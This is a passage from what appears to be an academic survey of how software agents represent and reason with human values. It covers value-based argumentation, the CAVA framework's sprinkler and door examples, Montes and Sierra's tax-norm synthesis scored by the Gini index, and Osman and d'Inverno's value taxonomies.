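Values have an advantage over preferences when the options change. If a ferry service opens, the holiday agent can't use its preference for planes over trains to assess the ferry. An agent that values comfort and saving money can assess the ferry as soon as it knows what the crossing is like and what it costs. However, softgoals have the same advantage, and so do Pollock's numbers if they are attached to features such as comfort. The agent needs something more general than a list of its options, but this need not be one of Schwartz's values.

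Values can also give people common terms for a disagreement. If Nina prefers locks and her neighbour prefers a ramp, and neither gives a reason, they can only vote or bargain. If she mentions security and he mentions equality, each can ask whether the other's proposal would serve the value behind it, and they can look for a third proposal that serves both values. Hal and Carla reached an agreement this way over the insulin, although they ranked life and property differently. A utility function wouldn't have helped them unless someone had broken it down into considerations they both recognised.

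Shared terms help only if people use them the same way. Nunes and Luck's commuter is secure if nobody robs him, while Nina may also want to feel safe at night. Two people who say they care about security may take longer to discover that they disagree.

### Whether values make better explanations

Cranefield and colleagues wanted agents to explain their decisions in terms of the moral values involved. Winikoff, Dignum and Dignum tested a related idea in 2018 and extended it with Galina Sidorenko in a 2021 journal article. They took the idea from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings". Valuings "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome", as when someone says that they like snow.

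In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe Jo, an academic visiting another university who wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. Ann has good free coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only if Ann is there. A shop sells very good coffee. Jo cares most about quality, and less about cost and distance.

Suppose Jo goes to the shop. To explain why, the program looks up the condition that let him go there (he had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was out), and his preference among the options that remained (very good coffee over bad). It can add the desire the action served, a preparatory step such as paying, or an earlier attempt that failed.

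Conditions alone can sometimes explain an agent's choice, without reference to its preferences. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* answers questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" using an agent's plans, their triggering events and preconditions, and a record of what the agent did. Suppose Jo went to the shop rather than to Ann's office. If Ann was out, her absence explains why he didn't go to her office. If she was in, he could have gone to either place, and only his preference explains why he chose the shop.

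In the first study, 109 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read about Jo. Each saw one of three behaviours and ranked five explanations of it:

- a valuing together with the relevant beliefs
- an abstract valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available"
- a concrete valuing, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's
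- beliefs alone
- the goal together with the beliefs that made the action possible

Participants preferred two explanations, the concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and beliefs, to the other three. In two of the three groups, they also preferred the combination to the concrete valuing. The abstract valuing came last in every group except the one where Jo had gone to the shop, which had the best coffee.

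*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a second study with a different scenario, in which a phone assistant called SAM unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Participants, many of them recruited through universities, again ranked five explanations, and 74 of them gave the answers about trust discussed below. A valuing here was a statement that the bus was quicker than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. The most popular explanation combined valuings with beliefs, followed by valuings alone and an explanation that included everything. The two explanations without valuings ranked last.

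| Part of the explanation | Change in the odds that people prefer it |
|---|---|
| Valuing | +1,002% (about 11 times the odds) |
| Belief | +127% |
| Desire | +72% |
| Link to a later step ("I needed to buy a ticket in order to…") | −69% |

The effect of valuings is large and consistent with the first study. The other figures are less reliable. Only one pair of explanations differed by a desire alone, and Winikoff and Sidorenko found no significant difference between the ranks of those two explanations. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

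Both studies measured which explanations people liked, but not whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the agent would do. Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked about trust, and found a moderate correlation (0.46) between trusting SAM and trusting technology in general. But every participant saw all five explanations, so the study could not show whether valuings made people trust SAM more.

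The results also partly support the sceptic, because Winikoff and colleagues model a valuing as a preference over options. An agent with preferences could say "This coffee is better than the kitchen's" without storing a value such as pleasure or security. No explanation in either study named such a value. Participants had a low opinion of the abstract coffee explanation, which suggests that a general appeal to security might not satisfy them either, unless the agent also said why one option was more secure than another.

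Valuings also explain only how an agent pursues a goal it already has. The program can explain why Jo went to the shop rather than the kitchen, but getting coffee is the top goal in his tree, and nothing in the tree explains why he wants it.

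## Giving security and equality a meaning through preferences

An agent that gives security as its reason for fitting a lock needs a way to tell which of two homes is more secure. Nina can see that her lock is old and her back window is broken, but she has to infer from these facts how secure her home is, and other people may infer something different.

### Why values resist definition

Nina can want security for her savings, her job and her health as well as her front door, and what makes each of these secure is different. In *The Value of Values*, Atkinson and Wyner (2013) list applying across situations as one of the features that distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions or objects. Even for one front door, Nina and her neighbour may mean different things by security. It is also something she never finishes achieving.

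Equality is no easier to define. The neighbour who wants a ramp at the front entrance thinks equality means that every tenant can use the same door. Another tenant might think it means spending the same amount on everyone, in which case a ramp that mainly helps two people would make the building less equal.

Miceli and Castelfranchi (1989), in *A cognitive approach to values*, trace these difficulties to the kind of belief a value is. They define an evaluation as a belief that something has the power to achieve a certain goal. "This lock is good for keeping burglars out" is an evaluation, and it could be proved wrong if a burglar forced the lock. A value is a "cut off" evaluation, one that lacks information about the goal. People who call altruism a value mean that it is good, but they don't specify what it is good for and may not know.

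This would explain why nobody can refute a value, since without a goal there is nothing to test it against. It would also explain why values are so indefinite, and why "security is good" can sound like an instruction as well as a description. A later paper, *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2000), adds that values are "terminal", which presumably means that people treat them as ends.

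A designer can't leave values indefinite, because a program can't act on "good" without further detail. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 agents, the function δ supplies that detail by labelling every move between states as promoting a value, demoting it or doing neither. This assumes that people agree on the labels. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values* (2010, first presented in 2009), van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues pointed out that people dispute whether a move promotes a value because they give the same value different meanings.

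The same authors developed the objection in a follow-up, *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (2011). With n states and m values, someone has to supply m × n² labels, or 100,000 for 100 states and ten values. If Nina's function labels the new lock + for security and her neighbour's labels it =, each can only report what the function returns. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later replaced the labels with rules, as in the 2016 version of their model. Van der Weide and colleagues had already defined a value as a preference instead.

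### Values as orderings

In the 2009 account, a value is a preference order over states, and argument schemes let an agent derive preferences and conclude that a move promotes a value. The follow-up gives one way to work this out in full, starting from a set Ω of possible outcomes. An outcome can include more than the state an action leads to, such as how pleasant the action was or what happened before it.

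A perspective p is an ordering of these outcomes, and ω₁ ≤ₚ ω₂ means that ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁ from that perspective. Security, equality and Nina's overall preferences are each a perspective. An ordering suits a value that no state fully achieves, because it can rank outcomes by security without requiring any of them to achieve it completely.

Few people could write down such an ordering for security directly. Van der Weide and colleagues therefore break an abstract perspective into more concrete ones until they reach attributes, which are properties that every outcome has, such as price or size. Suppose that locks come in grades from 1 to 5, and that Nina could replace her grade 1 lock with a grade 4 lock. She can argue as follows:

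1. A higher grade means a stronger lock, so the outcome with the new lock is better from the perspective of strength.
2. Strength positively influences resistance to burglars, so the new lock is presumably better from that perspective.
3. Resistance to burglars positively influences security, so the new lock is presumably better for security.
4. Security positively influences Nina's own preferences, so she presumably prefers the new lock.

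The first step holds without exception. The other steps use an argument scheme: if ω₂ is better than ω₁ from p, and p positively influences q, then ω₂ is presumably better from q. A matching scheme handles negative influence, as when higher costs make an outcome worse for the buyer.

The ordering now determines the labels that δ supplied. A move from ω₁ to ω₂ promotes security if ω₂ ranks higher for security, demotes it if ω₂ ranks lower, and is neutral if they are equally good. If the ordering doesn't compare the two outcomes, the move has no label.

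Nina's neighbour, who thinks that new locks make people careless about their windows, can now give his reasons. He can argue that carelessness negatively influences security and that the outcome with the new lock involves more carelessness. He can also deny one of Nina's premises, or claim an exception that blocks a step in her argument.

Exceptions are less effective in this formalism than they should be because Van der Weide and colleagues make positive influence transitive. If strength influences resistance to burglars and resistance influences security, then strength influences security. They argue that this adds no conclusions an agent couldn't already reach link by link, but that holds only until someone objects to a link. Suppose the neighbour points out that, with the back window broken, a stronger lock leaves the home just as easy to burgle. He has blocked step 2, but Nina can skip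 it by arguing directly from strength to security, and he then has to object to that argument too.

### Buying a house

Van der Weide and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that lives in a suburb and could buy one of two houses. It wants low costs, fun and comfort. For it, fun means living somewhere central, where it can go out with friends, and comfort means quiet and space. For another agent in the paper, fun means being close to nature. Both agents value fun, but decomposing that value shows that they want different things.

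| | Current house | Downtown house | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 m² | 50 m² | 100 m² |
| Price | Nothing | $220,000 | $190,000 |
| Centrality | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Quiet | Middle | Lowest | Highest |

The agent ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort. The downtown house is more fun than the current one, but it costs more, and the argument from costs defeats the argument from fun. The agent therefore prefers to stay where it is.

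The same ranking rules out the village house, a case the paper doesn't work through. The house is bigger, quieter and more central than the current one, but it costs more than staying. An agent that puts costs first will never buy any house, even for a dollar. Van der Weide and colleagues notice a similar problem, where saving one dollar outweighs any difference in location, and suggest adding distances between the values of an attribute.

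Their account also explains how a value with no end point can give rise to a goal the agent can achieve. A goal is a set of satisfactory values for one attribute. One scheme sets the goal at the best attribute value the agent can achieve, and another accepts any that is good enough. Nina's security has no upper limit, but she can achieve the goal of "a lock of grade 4 or better".

The house-buying agent adopts four goals: at least 60 m², at most $200,000, a downtown location, and a quiet neighbourhood, which means a suburb or a village. It can't achieve the last two together. The current house and the village house each meet every goal except the downtown location, so the goals provide no reason to choose between them, although the village house is 40 m² larger. Goals make it quicker to check a long list of houses, but they discard any difference between houses that meet the threshold. The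 authors leave open how an agent could justify the threshold.

### Arguing about whether a value is promoted

Atkinson and Wyner describe a simpler way to make the link between a value and a decision open to argument, using a scheme that Bench-Capon and his colleagues designed for legal cases. In one old English case, a man made his living by luring ducks to his pond, and a rival scared them away. Under the scheme, the plaintiff argues that he was pursuing his livelihood, and that deciding for a plaintiff who is pursuing his livelihood promotes productivity, so deciding for him promotes productivity. The defendant can dispute whether the pond was a livelihood or whether such decisions make anyone more productive. But the scheme only applies the general link to this case, and doesn't give the plaintiff an argument for the link itself.

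In *Arguments About Values*, Verheij (2013) allows arguments about the link itself. He uses a logic called DefLog, in which p → q means that p supports q, and p → ×q means that p attacks q. These arrow statements are themselves sentences, so other sentences can support or attack them. Promoting a value means supporting it, and demoting it means attacking it. Nina's claim becomes *lock → security*. Her neighbour's reply is *carelessness → ×(lock → security)*, which attacks the step from the lock to security without denying that the lock is strong or that security matters.

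The value-based frameworks that the Liverpool agents use assign each argument one value in advance. In DefLog, a policy can promote one value and demote another, and people can argue about whether it does either. Verheij shows informally how to translate a value-based framework into DefLog and expects that an exact correspondence could be proved. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon reach a similar result by adding a second level of arguments about which values the first-level arguments promote.

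Verheij's example is less convincing than his logic. Dutch homeowners could deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income. A laissez-faire liberal would object that the deduction inflates house prices and so demotes a free housing market. The VVD, a liberal party that led the government at the time, defended the deduction because it kept taxes low for people with higher incomes. In Verheij's diagram, the VVD's preference for low taxes attacks the claim that the deduction demotes a free market.

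But preferring low taxes is not evidence that the deduction leaves the market free. A VVD politician could admit that it distorts prices and still think it worthwhile. To attack the claim of demotion, he would need a reason to think that house prices would be just as high without the deduction. Verheij handles preferences better in his translation of value-based frameworks, where a preference for one value stops one argument from defeating another without changing any claims about the facts.

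### From hens to features

Engineers face a related problem when they build something that must respect a value. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a hierarchy that runs from values through norms to design requirements, where "norms" covers more specific aims as well as rules of conduct. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises his example, in which the value of animal welfare leads to concerns such as litter for hens, and these lead to requirements such as a number of nests per hen. An inspector can count nests, but the right number doesn't follow from the concept of animal welfare, so someone who knows about hens has to judge it.

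McKinlay and colleagues built a similar hierarchy into an argumentation framework called Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment. They took van der Weide and colleagues' idea of tracing decisions up through a hierarchy of values, and added a way for the hierarchy to change with the circumstances. Their running example is an automatic garden sprinkler, which should keep the garden watered without wasting water.

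| Part of the model | What it is | In the sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Abstract factors that nobody can observe | Functioning, conservation |
| Features | Observable proxies for the values | Whether the garden is watered, how much water is used |
| Options | The choices available | Activate, don't activate |
| Influences | Links from features to values, and from values to more abstract values | Watering influences functioning, water use influences conservation |
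| Perspectives | Preferences between states of a feature, or between the features or values that influence a value | Watered over dry, no water used over some, functioning over conservation |

Two functions complete the model, one listing the possible states of each feature and the other giving the state that each option produces. The influences can't run in a circle, and all of them lead to a single "root value". The root may stand for one ultimate value, such as utility, or for several values that the designer can't or needn't combine any further.

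An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature, and the chain of values from that feature to the root. Two arguments can conflict where their chains meet. One attacks the other if a perspective applies there and doesn't favour the other argument. The lowest meeting point where the perspective favours one of them takes priority. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. This is stricter than Dung's test, under which other arguments can also defend it.

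An option is "credulously" acceptable if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is "sceptically" acceptable if every acceptable argument would remain acceptable with this option substituted for the one the argument supports. Roughly, a sceptically acceptable option does at least as well as the others on every consideration that still counts.

### The sprinkler in dry weather and in rain

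There are four possible arguments about the sprinkler, one for each combination of an option and a feature. Some of the arguments CAVA constructs are poor, such as the one for activating the sprinkler based on how much water it uses.

| Argument | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Activate, given the effect on the garden | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Don't activate, given the effect on the garden | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
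| Activate, given the water used | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Don't activate, given the water used | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

In dry weather, activating the sprinkler is the only way to water the garden. Leaving it off saves water, but functioning ranks above conservation, so the argument from watering defeats the argument from saving water and the sprinkler comes on.

Rain introduces a new context. A context is a set of conditions together with changes that can add or remove any part of the model. If two contexts conflict, the one with the more specific conditions takes precedence. In the rain context, the garden is watered whether or not the sprinkler comes on, and functioning no longer ranks above conservation. Three arguments are now acceptable, compared with one in dry weather. Not activating the sprinkler is sceptically acceptable, because it is as good for the garden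 as activating it and better for conservation. Activating it is only credulously acceptable, so the sprinkler stays off.

This is the right result, but it depends on the second change. Suppose the rain waters the garden and functioning still ranks above conservation. The two arguments about the garden are then equally good, and both defeat the argument from saving water. Both options are sceptically acceptable, and the system has no reason to leave the sprinkler off. Keeping the garden alive is still as important in the rain, but the sprinkler makes no difference to it, so the choice should depend on conservation. CAVA has no rule for setting aside a value on which the options tie, so the designer has to anticipate the tie and remove the ranking by hand.

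### A front door at night

The same structure can give security a meaning for a household agent that controls Nina's front door at night. The agent can double-lock the door, which makes it hard to force but slow to open from the inside, because she has to find a key. It can also leave the door on the latch, which makes it easy to force but quick to open in a fire. Two features, resistance and escape, influence security, which improves when the door is harder to force and when the way out is faster.

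If Nina doesn't rank the features, the argument from resistance for double-locking the door and the argument from escape for using the latch are both credulously acceptable, but neither is sceptically acceptable. The agent therefore has a reason for each option but reaches no decision. If she ranks resistance first, the agent double-locks the door.

Contexts let her put resistance first when the house is empty and escape first when there is smoke. But if there is smoke in the empty house, both contexts apply and neither is more specific. McKinlay and colleagues require one of two conflicting contexts to refine the other, so their framework can't combine these two into a model. Nina's designer would have to rewrite the conditions, for example by limiting the smoke context to times when someone is at home.

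CAVA handles compromises less well. Suppose the door also has a single lock that is nearly as strong as the double lock and takes only a second longer to open than the latch. Most people would choose it. In CAVA, with the features unranked, the double lock defeats the single lock on resistance and the latch defeats it on escape, and it can't attack either of them. The single lock therefore isn't credulously acceptable, although both extremes are. McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge that their definition favours arguments that support a value as far as possible, and that an agent might do better to look for options that are good enough.

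The designer could get this result by describing the features more coarsely, with only two states each, "good enough" and "not good enough". The single lock is then good enough on both features and becomes the only sceptically acceptable option. However, a state that counts as good enough is very close to what van der Weide and colleagues call a goal, and CAVA has no goals. Its options support increasingly abstract values directly, and McKinlay and colleagues leave its relation to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's goal-based reasoning for further work. The door example suggests one possible connection, in which a goal is a set of satisfactory states of a feature and the value explains why those states are satisfactory.

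### Values that nobody can compare

Nina's housing association has to choose between locks and a ramp, and the choice is between two values rather than two features of one value. In CAVA, security and equality would both influence the root, and the designer could leave them unranked. The locks are then credulously acceptable because of security, and the ramp because of equality. Leaving the values unranked is more honest than inventing a ranking the tenants don't have. The house-buying agent couldn't do the same, because van der Weide and colleagues give each agent a complete ranking of its perspectives. A single perspective may still leave some outcomes uncompared.

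But leaving two values unranked can mean that they are equally important or that nobody can compare them. A small discount on the locks should settle the matter if the tenants thought the locks and the ramp exactly equal in value, but it needn't if they couldn't compare them. CAVA's strict partial orders represent both cases in the same way, because they can record only that one thing is better than another. If the designer added cost as another unranked value, the discount would give the tenants one more reason to choose the locks, but the ramp would remain acceptable. The orderings of outcomes that van der Weide and colleagues use can distinguish the two cases, since two outcomes are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

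### Where the chains end

All of these designs let agents argue about more than δ did, but each relies on preferences or links that someone supplied. A watered garden ranks above a dry one because the sprinkler's designer wrote that pair into the model. Van der Weide and colleagues let an agent deny that size influences comfort, but their only scheme for arguing that it does is to combine existing links. Verheij's logic lets people support or attack any arrow, but their arguments must still start from sentences that somebody assumes. Pollock would trace the preferences to how well the agent would like each situation if it knew the facts, but none of these designs derives them that way.

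Supplied preferences do less harm at the bottom of a hierarchy than at the top. Nina and her neighbour may disagree about security but agree that a door that resists a crowbar is better than one that doesn't. The more they agree about such details, the more of their original disagreement they can resolve. But they may still disagree about how much escape matters compared with resistance, and they can't resolve that with facts about the door.

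The chains also don't supply what Miceli and Castelfranchi found missing from a value, a "cut off" evaluation that doesn't specify what the valued thing is good for. Breaking security down into resistance and escape explains what makes a home secure, but not what security is good for. In CAVA, the chain stops at the root value, which has no features of its own and no reasons behind it. Nina can therefore justify her desire for a lock by referring to security, and explain exactly what she means by security, without justifying security itself.

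Galahad could define national purity in the same way. He could list observable features, rank their states, and explain fully why destroying Paraguayans would serve his value. His critics would at least know what he meant by purity, and could challenge each step of his explanation. If every step were correct, they could object only to the value itself.

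## Defining a value by something measurable

An ordering can show that one home is more secure than another, but not by how much. A function that gives every state a score can show both. As with an ordering, a change promotes the value if it leads to a better state, which here means one with a higher score.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define the meaning of a value v as a function

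f_v: S → [−1, 1]

Here S is the set of possible states of a whole group of agents. A score near 1 means the state serves the value very well, near −1 that it strongly opposes the value, and 0 that it is neutral. The earlier model in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represented values through preferences instead.

Each function applies only to one setting. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in a tax debate, but splitting the chores evenly between partners at home. Montes and Sierra follow Schwartz in saying that an abstract value becomes a goal when it is relevant to a situation. Their "goal" is to maximize f_v, so it gives the agents a direction rather than a state to reach. The designer chooses the function, and the agents never work out for themselves what equality means.

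### Two measures of equality

Montes and Sierra's main example is a society that collects and redistributes taxes. They measure its equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of economic inequality. If xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth, then

GI = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The equality score reverses and stretches this scale:

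f_eq = 1 − 2 × GI

Suppose four people have incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The differences between pairs of incomes add up to 20, or 40 when each pair counts twice. The average income is 5, so the index is 40 / (2 × 16 × 5) = 0.25. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes.

| Change | Incomes | Gini index | Equality score | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
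| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6 |
| The richest gives 2 to the poorest | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Every income halves | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Everyone receives 2 more | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 6 |

The transfer from richest to poorest improves equality by either measure, but the measures give different results for the other two changes. An agent that uses the Gini index has a reason to give everyone 2 more but not to halve incomes, and the reverse is true for an agent that uses the gap. Both measures are reasonable. After incomes halve, the richest person still earns four times as much as the poorest, but the poorest needs only 3 more to catch up. The two agents could therefore both cite equality, get their facts right, and still justify different goals.

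Few people would want to halve everyone's income for the sake of equality, presumably because they also care how much people have. *The AI Economist* (2020), which designs tax policies for a simulated economy, accounts for this by multiplying equality by productivity. If productivity means total income, halving every income halves the product. The paper also adjusts the Gini index for population size, so that equality is 0 when one agent owns everything. Without this adjustment, the index for four people can't exceed 0.75, so a score of −0.5 on Montes and Sierra's scale is the worst possible result for four people but not for 200.

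### Searching for the norms that score best

Designers often choose norms with a function that lists how far each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* points out that researchers rarely explain such functions mathematically. Montes and Sierra object to taking a norm's support for a value as given, because they think it depends on what happens when the norm is in force. They therefore simulate the results. For a set of norms N, the alignment with a value v is

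Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

E is the expected score, which Montes and Sierra estimate by averaging over many simulated paths of the society under N. They score only the last state on each path, so a policy that leaves most people destitute for nine rounds and makes everyone equal in the tenth and final round would score as well as one that keeps them equal throughout. They mention that a designer could score every state along the path instead, but would then have to choose how to combine the scores, for example by taking the average or the worst.

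Their society has 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the model sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. Four norms govern each round:

- **Tax rates:** the share of their wealth that members of each group pay into a common fund.
- **Redistribution:** the share of the fund that each group receives, after the fund has grown by 5%.
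- **Detection:** the probability of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50%.
- **Fines:** the extra share of wealth that a caught evader pays.

Besides equality, Montes and Sierra score fairness, which they take to mean that tax evaders should suffer for evading. If q is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group, the fairness score is 2q − 1. A genetic algorithm then searches for good norms. It starts with 100 random sets of tax rates, shares, detection rates and fines, combines sets that score well to make new ones, and repeats. It tests each set on 500 simulated paths of ten rounds.

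| What the search maximised | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, compared with 0.33 at the start. Under the norms that achieve it, every group pays between 20% and 35% of its wealth and receives between 13% and 26% of the fund. To see why this works, suppose everyone paid 27% and received an equal share of the fund. Each agent's distance from the average would shrink by 27% every round, and only about 4% of it would remain after ten rounds.

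Montes and Sierra adjusted the product so that two negative scores can't combine into a positive one. The highest product the search found was 0.66.

They also calculate how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the improvement from adding a norm over every order in which the norms could be introduced. The best norms for equality improve on the starting state by 0.61, of which the tax rates contribute 0.50 and the fines only 0.01. Equality is therefore a good reason for the tax rates but hardly a reason for the fines. Detection, redistribution and fines each contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 to fairness, and the tax rates contribute 0.19.

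A measure can also show that norms work against a value. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) compares combinations of norms in a simulation. Some of the norms are "aporophobic", meaning they discriminate against poor people. Combinations with a higher proportion of aporophobic norms generally have a higher Gini index.

### A graph from values to properties

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) uses a graph called a value taxonomy to show how the designer got from an abstract value to something measurable, which a single formula doesn't show. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top, more specific versions of it are below, and properties that a computer can check are at the bottom. CAVA, the framework behind the garden sprinkler, also connects abstract values to observable features, but it compares the states of a feature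 by preference, while Osman and d'Inverno measure how far each property holds.

Formally, a taxonomy is a triple (N, E, I). N is the set of nodes, E is the set of links from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives nodes an importance, from −1 to 1 in the paper's example. The links can't form a cycle, and a property can't have any nodes below it. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can fall under both equality and social justice.

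The importance of a parent has to be an average of the importance of its children. Osman and d'Inverno derive this from three requirements: the order of the children makes no difference, a parent whose children all have the same importance has that importance too, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. They use a simple average, so, oddly, adding a minor child can make the parent less important. If fairness has one child with an importance of 0.9, and the designer adds a minor aspect of fairness with an importance of 0.1, the importance of fairness falls to 0.5.

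*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) uses the example of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. The paper reports that a community of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who constantly asked for help and never offered any. A community that supports older people rejected this definition. It wanted its older members to feel free to ask for help without volunteering, so it defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The paper's taxonomy of values keeps both meanings, and each community gives them its own weights.

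The alignment of a community's behaviour with a value is

A = Σ I(p) × sd(p) / number of properties

where I(p) is the importance of property p and sd(p) is the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it. Suppose that balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and that an even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

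This score is hard to interpret because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total importance. Even if the community fully satisfied both properties, it would score only 0.75. Adding a third property with zero importance, which is supposed to be irrelevant, would lower the score from 0.475 to 0.32 unless the designer left it out of the count. Scores from communities with different weights are therefore not comparable.

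The taxonomy also has a branch for fitting rewards, which reflects the idea that some tasks are more demanding than others. Only properties affect the fairness score, and nobody has yet defined one for this branch, so the score would stay the same if the same volunteers did all the demanding tasks without extra reward. But anyone who looks at the graph can see that the property is missing, which would be harder to notice in a single formula.

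### Whether a system can give equality as its reason

Some systems serve a value without representing it. Arias and colleagues' system for school placement is meant to promote educational equality but represents only the criteria for admission. If a girl gets a place because one criterion favours children from poor families, the system can explain the decision by citing her family's income and that criterion, but it can't explain why the criterion is a good one because it has no information about how equal the children's education is.

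The designer could make the system add "in order to promote equality" to every explanation, but it would add the same words even if the criterion were driving richer families into private schools and making education less equal. Equality may well be why people chose the criterion, and it may justify giving Leila the place, but the system didn't use it as a consideration. Morgan and Wyner draw a similar distinction between an agent that represents a goal and one that merely happens to reach a good outcome.

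Equality is more plausibly a reason for the choices made by Montes and Sierra's search than for the behavior of the 200 agents in the simulation. The search chooses different norms if the designer replaces the equality score with the fairness score, so we can accurately say that it chose the tax rates because they lower the Gini index. By contrast, the honest agents always pay and the evaders always try not to, whatever the effect on equality.

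However, the program's explanation goes no further than the Gini index. A lower index counts as more equality only because the designer chose that function. A school system would need a similar choice, perhaps between measuring equality by the gap in exam results between rich and poor children or by the gap in their chances of getting into their preferred school. A lottery could equalise the chances but leave the results as unequal as before.

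### Pursuing the measure at the value's expense

An agent may raise its score on a measure in ways that harm the value being measured. For example, the norms that score best for fairness in the tax model take 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups in each round. Evaders who escape detection tend to end up in these groups. The middle group receives the largest share of the fund. The poorest group pays only 1% of its wealth but receives only 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it have little chance of getting out.

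The poorest group always has 40 members, and only ten agents are evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck in that group too. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. Most people would not call it fair to keep honest people poor in order to punish ten evaders, but the fairness score is still 0.93 because it depends only on where the evaders end up.

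The score also ignores how much poorer the evaders are, so finishing last by a few coins counts as the same punishment as losing everything. Under the norms that score best for equality, the Gini index is 0.025, which means that two agents chosen at random differ on average by only 5% of the average wealth. It therefore hardly matters who is richest, even though the rankings look like a serious failure of fairness: about 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group, and in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest agents.

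A measure can also simply be wrong. Osman and d'Inverno define balanced give and take by the condition

requests / offers > 1

and the satisfaction of the property rises with this ratio. Suppose that the highest possible ratio is 5. A member who asks for help five times and offers it once gets the maximum score of 1, while one who offers five times and asks once gets −0.8. The single parents wanted to discourage members who only ask, and this formula rewards them. The ratio is almost certainly upside down, since Osman and d'Inverno's own definition of a taxonomy gives the example of a member who offers help more often than asking for it.

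The best defence of explicit measures is that people can find mistakes like this one. Anyone who knows what the single parents wanted can check the formula against it and invert the ratio. Nobody could have checked the 0.7 that linked Nina's lock to security this way, because it didn't come from a formula. Montes and Sierra expect designers to examine the norms that the search produces and, if they are unacceptable, change the measure and run the search again. Designers could, for example, make an honest agent's poverty lower the fairness score.

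People can also dispute a measure without mistakes, as the community for older people did with balanced give and take. Software agents might be able to take part in such disputes. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) describes agents that can judge norms by the values they believe another agent holds, so Nina's agent could check whether a rule that looks fair to her would also look fair to her neighbour.

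However, being able to inspect a measure only helps if someone does. Osman and d'Inverno's longer paper repeats the upside-down ratio. They also expect community members to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to write the properties, so the people who know best what fairness means to them may never read the formula for it.

People may notice from its effects that a measurable definition of a value is inadequate. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the uHelp app first measures fairness by comparing how many requests a member makes with how often others have chosen that member to help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody chooses them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The engineers then add a property that counts offers instead. If fairness were only the original measure, shutting these volunteers out would have been fair by definition, and nobody would have had a reason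 to change the measure.

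## Choosing between goals when values conflict

An agent can measure how far a goal would promote a value, but many goals promote one value and demote another. Suppose Nina alone decides how her housing association spends this year's repair money, which will pay for only one project. Goal A, to make the ground-floor doors hard to force, promotes security by 0.6 but demotes equality by 0.2 because some tenants can't turn the stiff new locks. Goal B, to let every tenant use the front entrance, could be achieved with a ramp. It promotes equality by 0.5 and doesn't affect security. Even if Nina accepts these figures, she still needs a rule for choosing between the goals.

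### Weights, rankings and no ranking

| Rule | Goal A (locks) | Goal B (ramp) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Ramp |
| Strict ranking, security first | +0.6 for security | 0 for security | Locks |
| No ranking | Better for security | Better for equality | No verdict |

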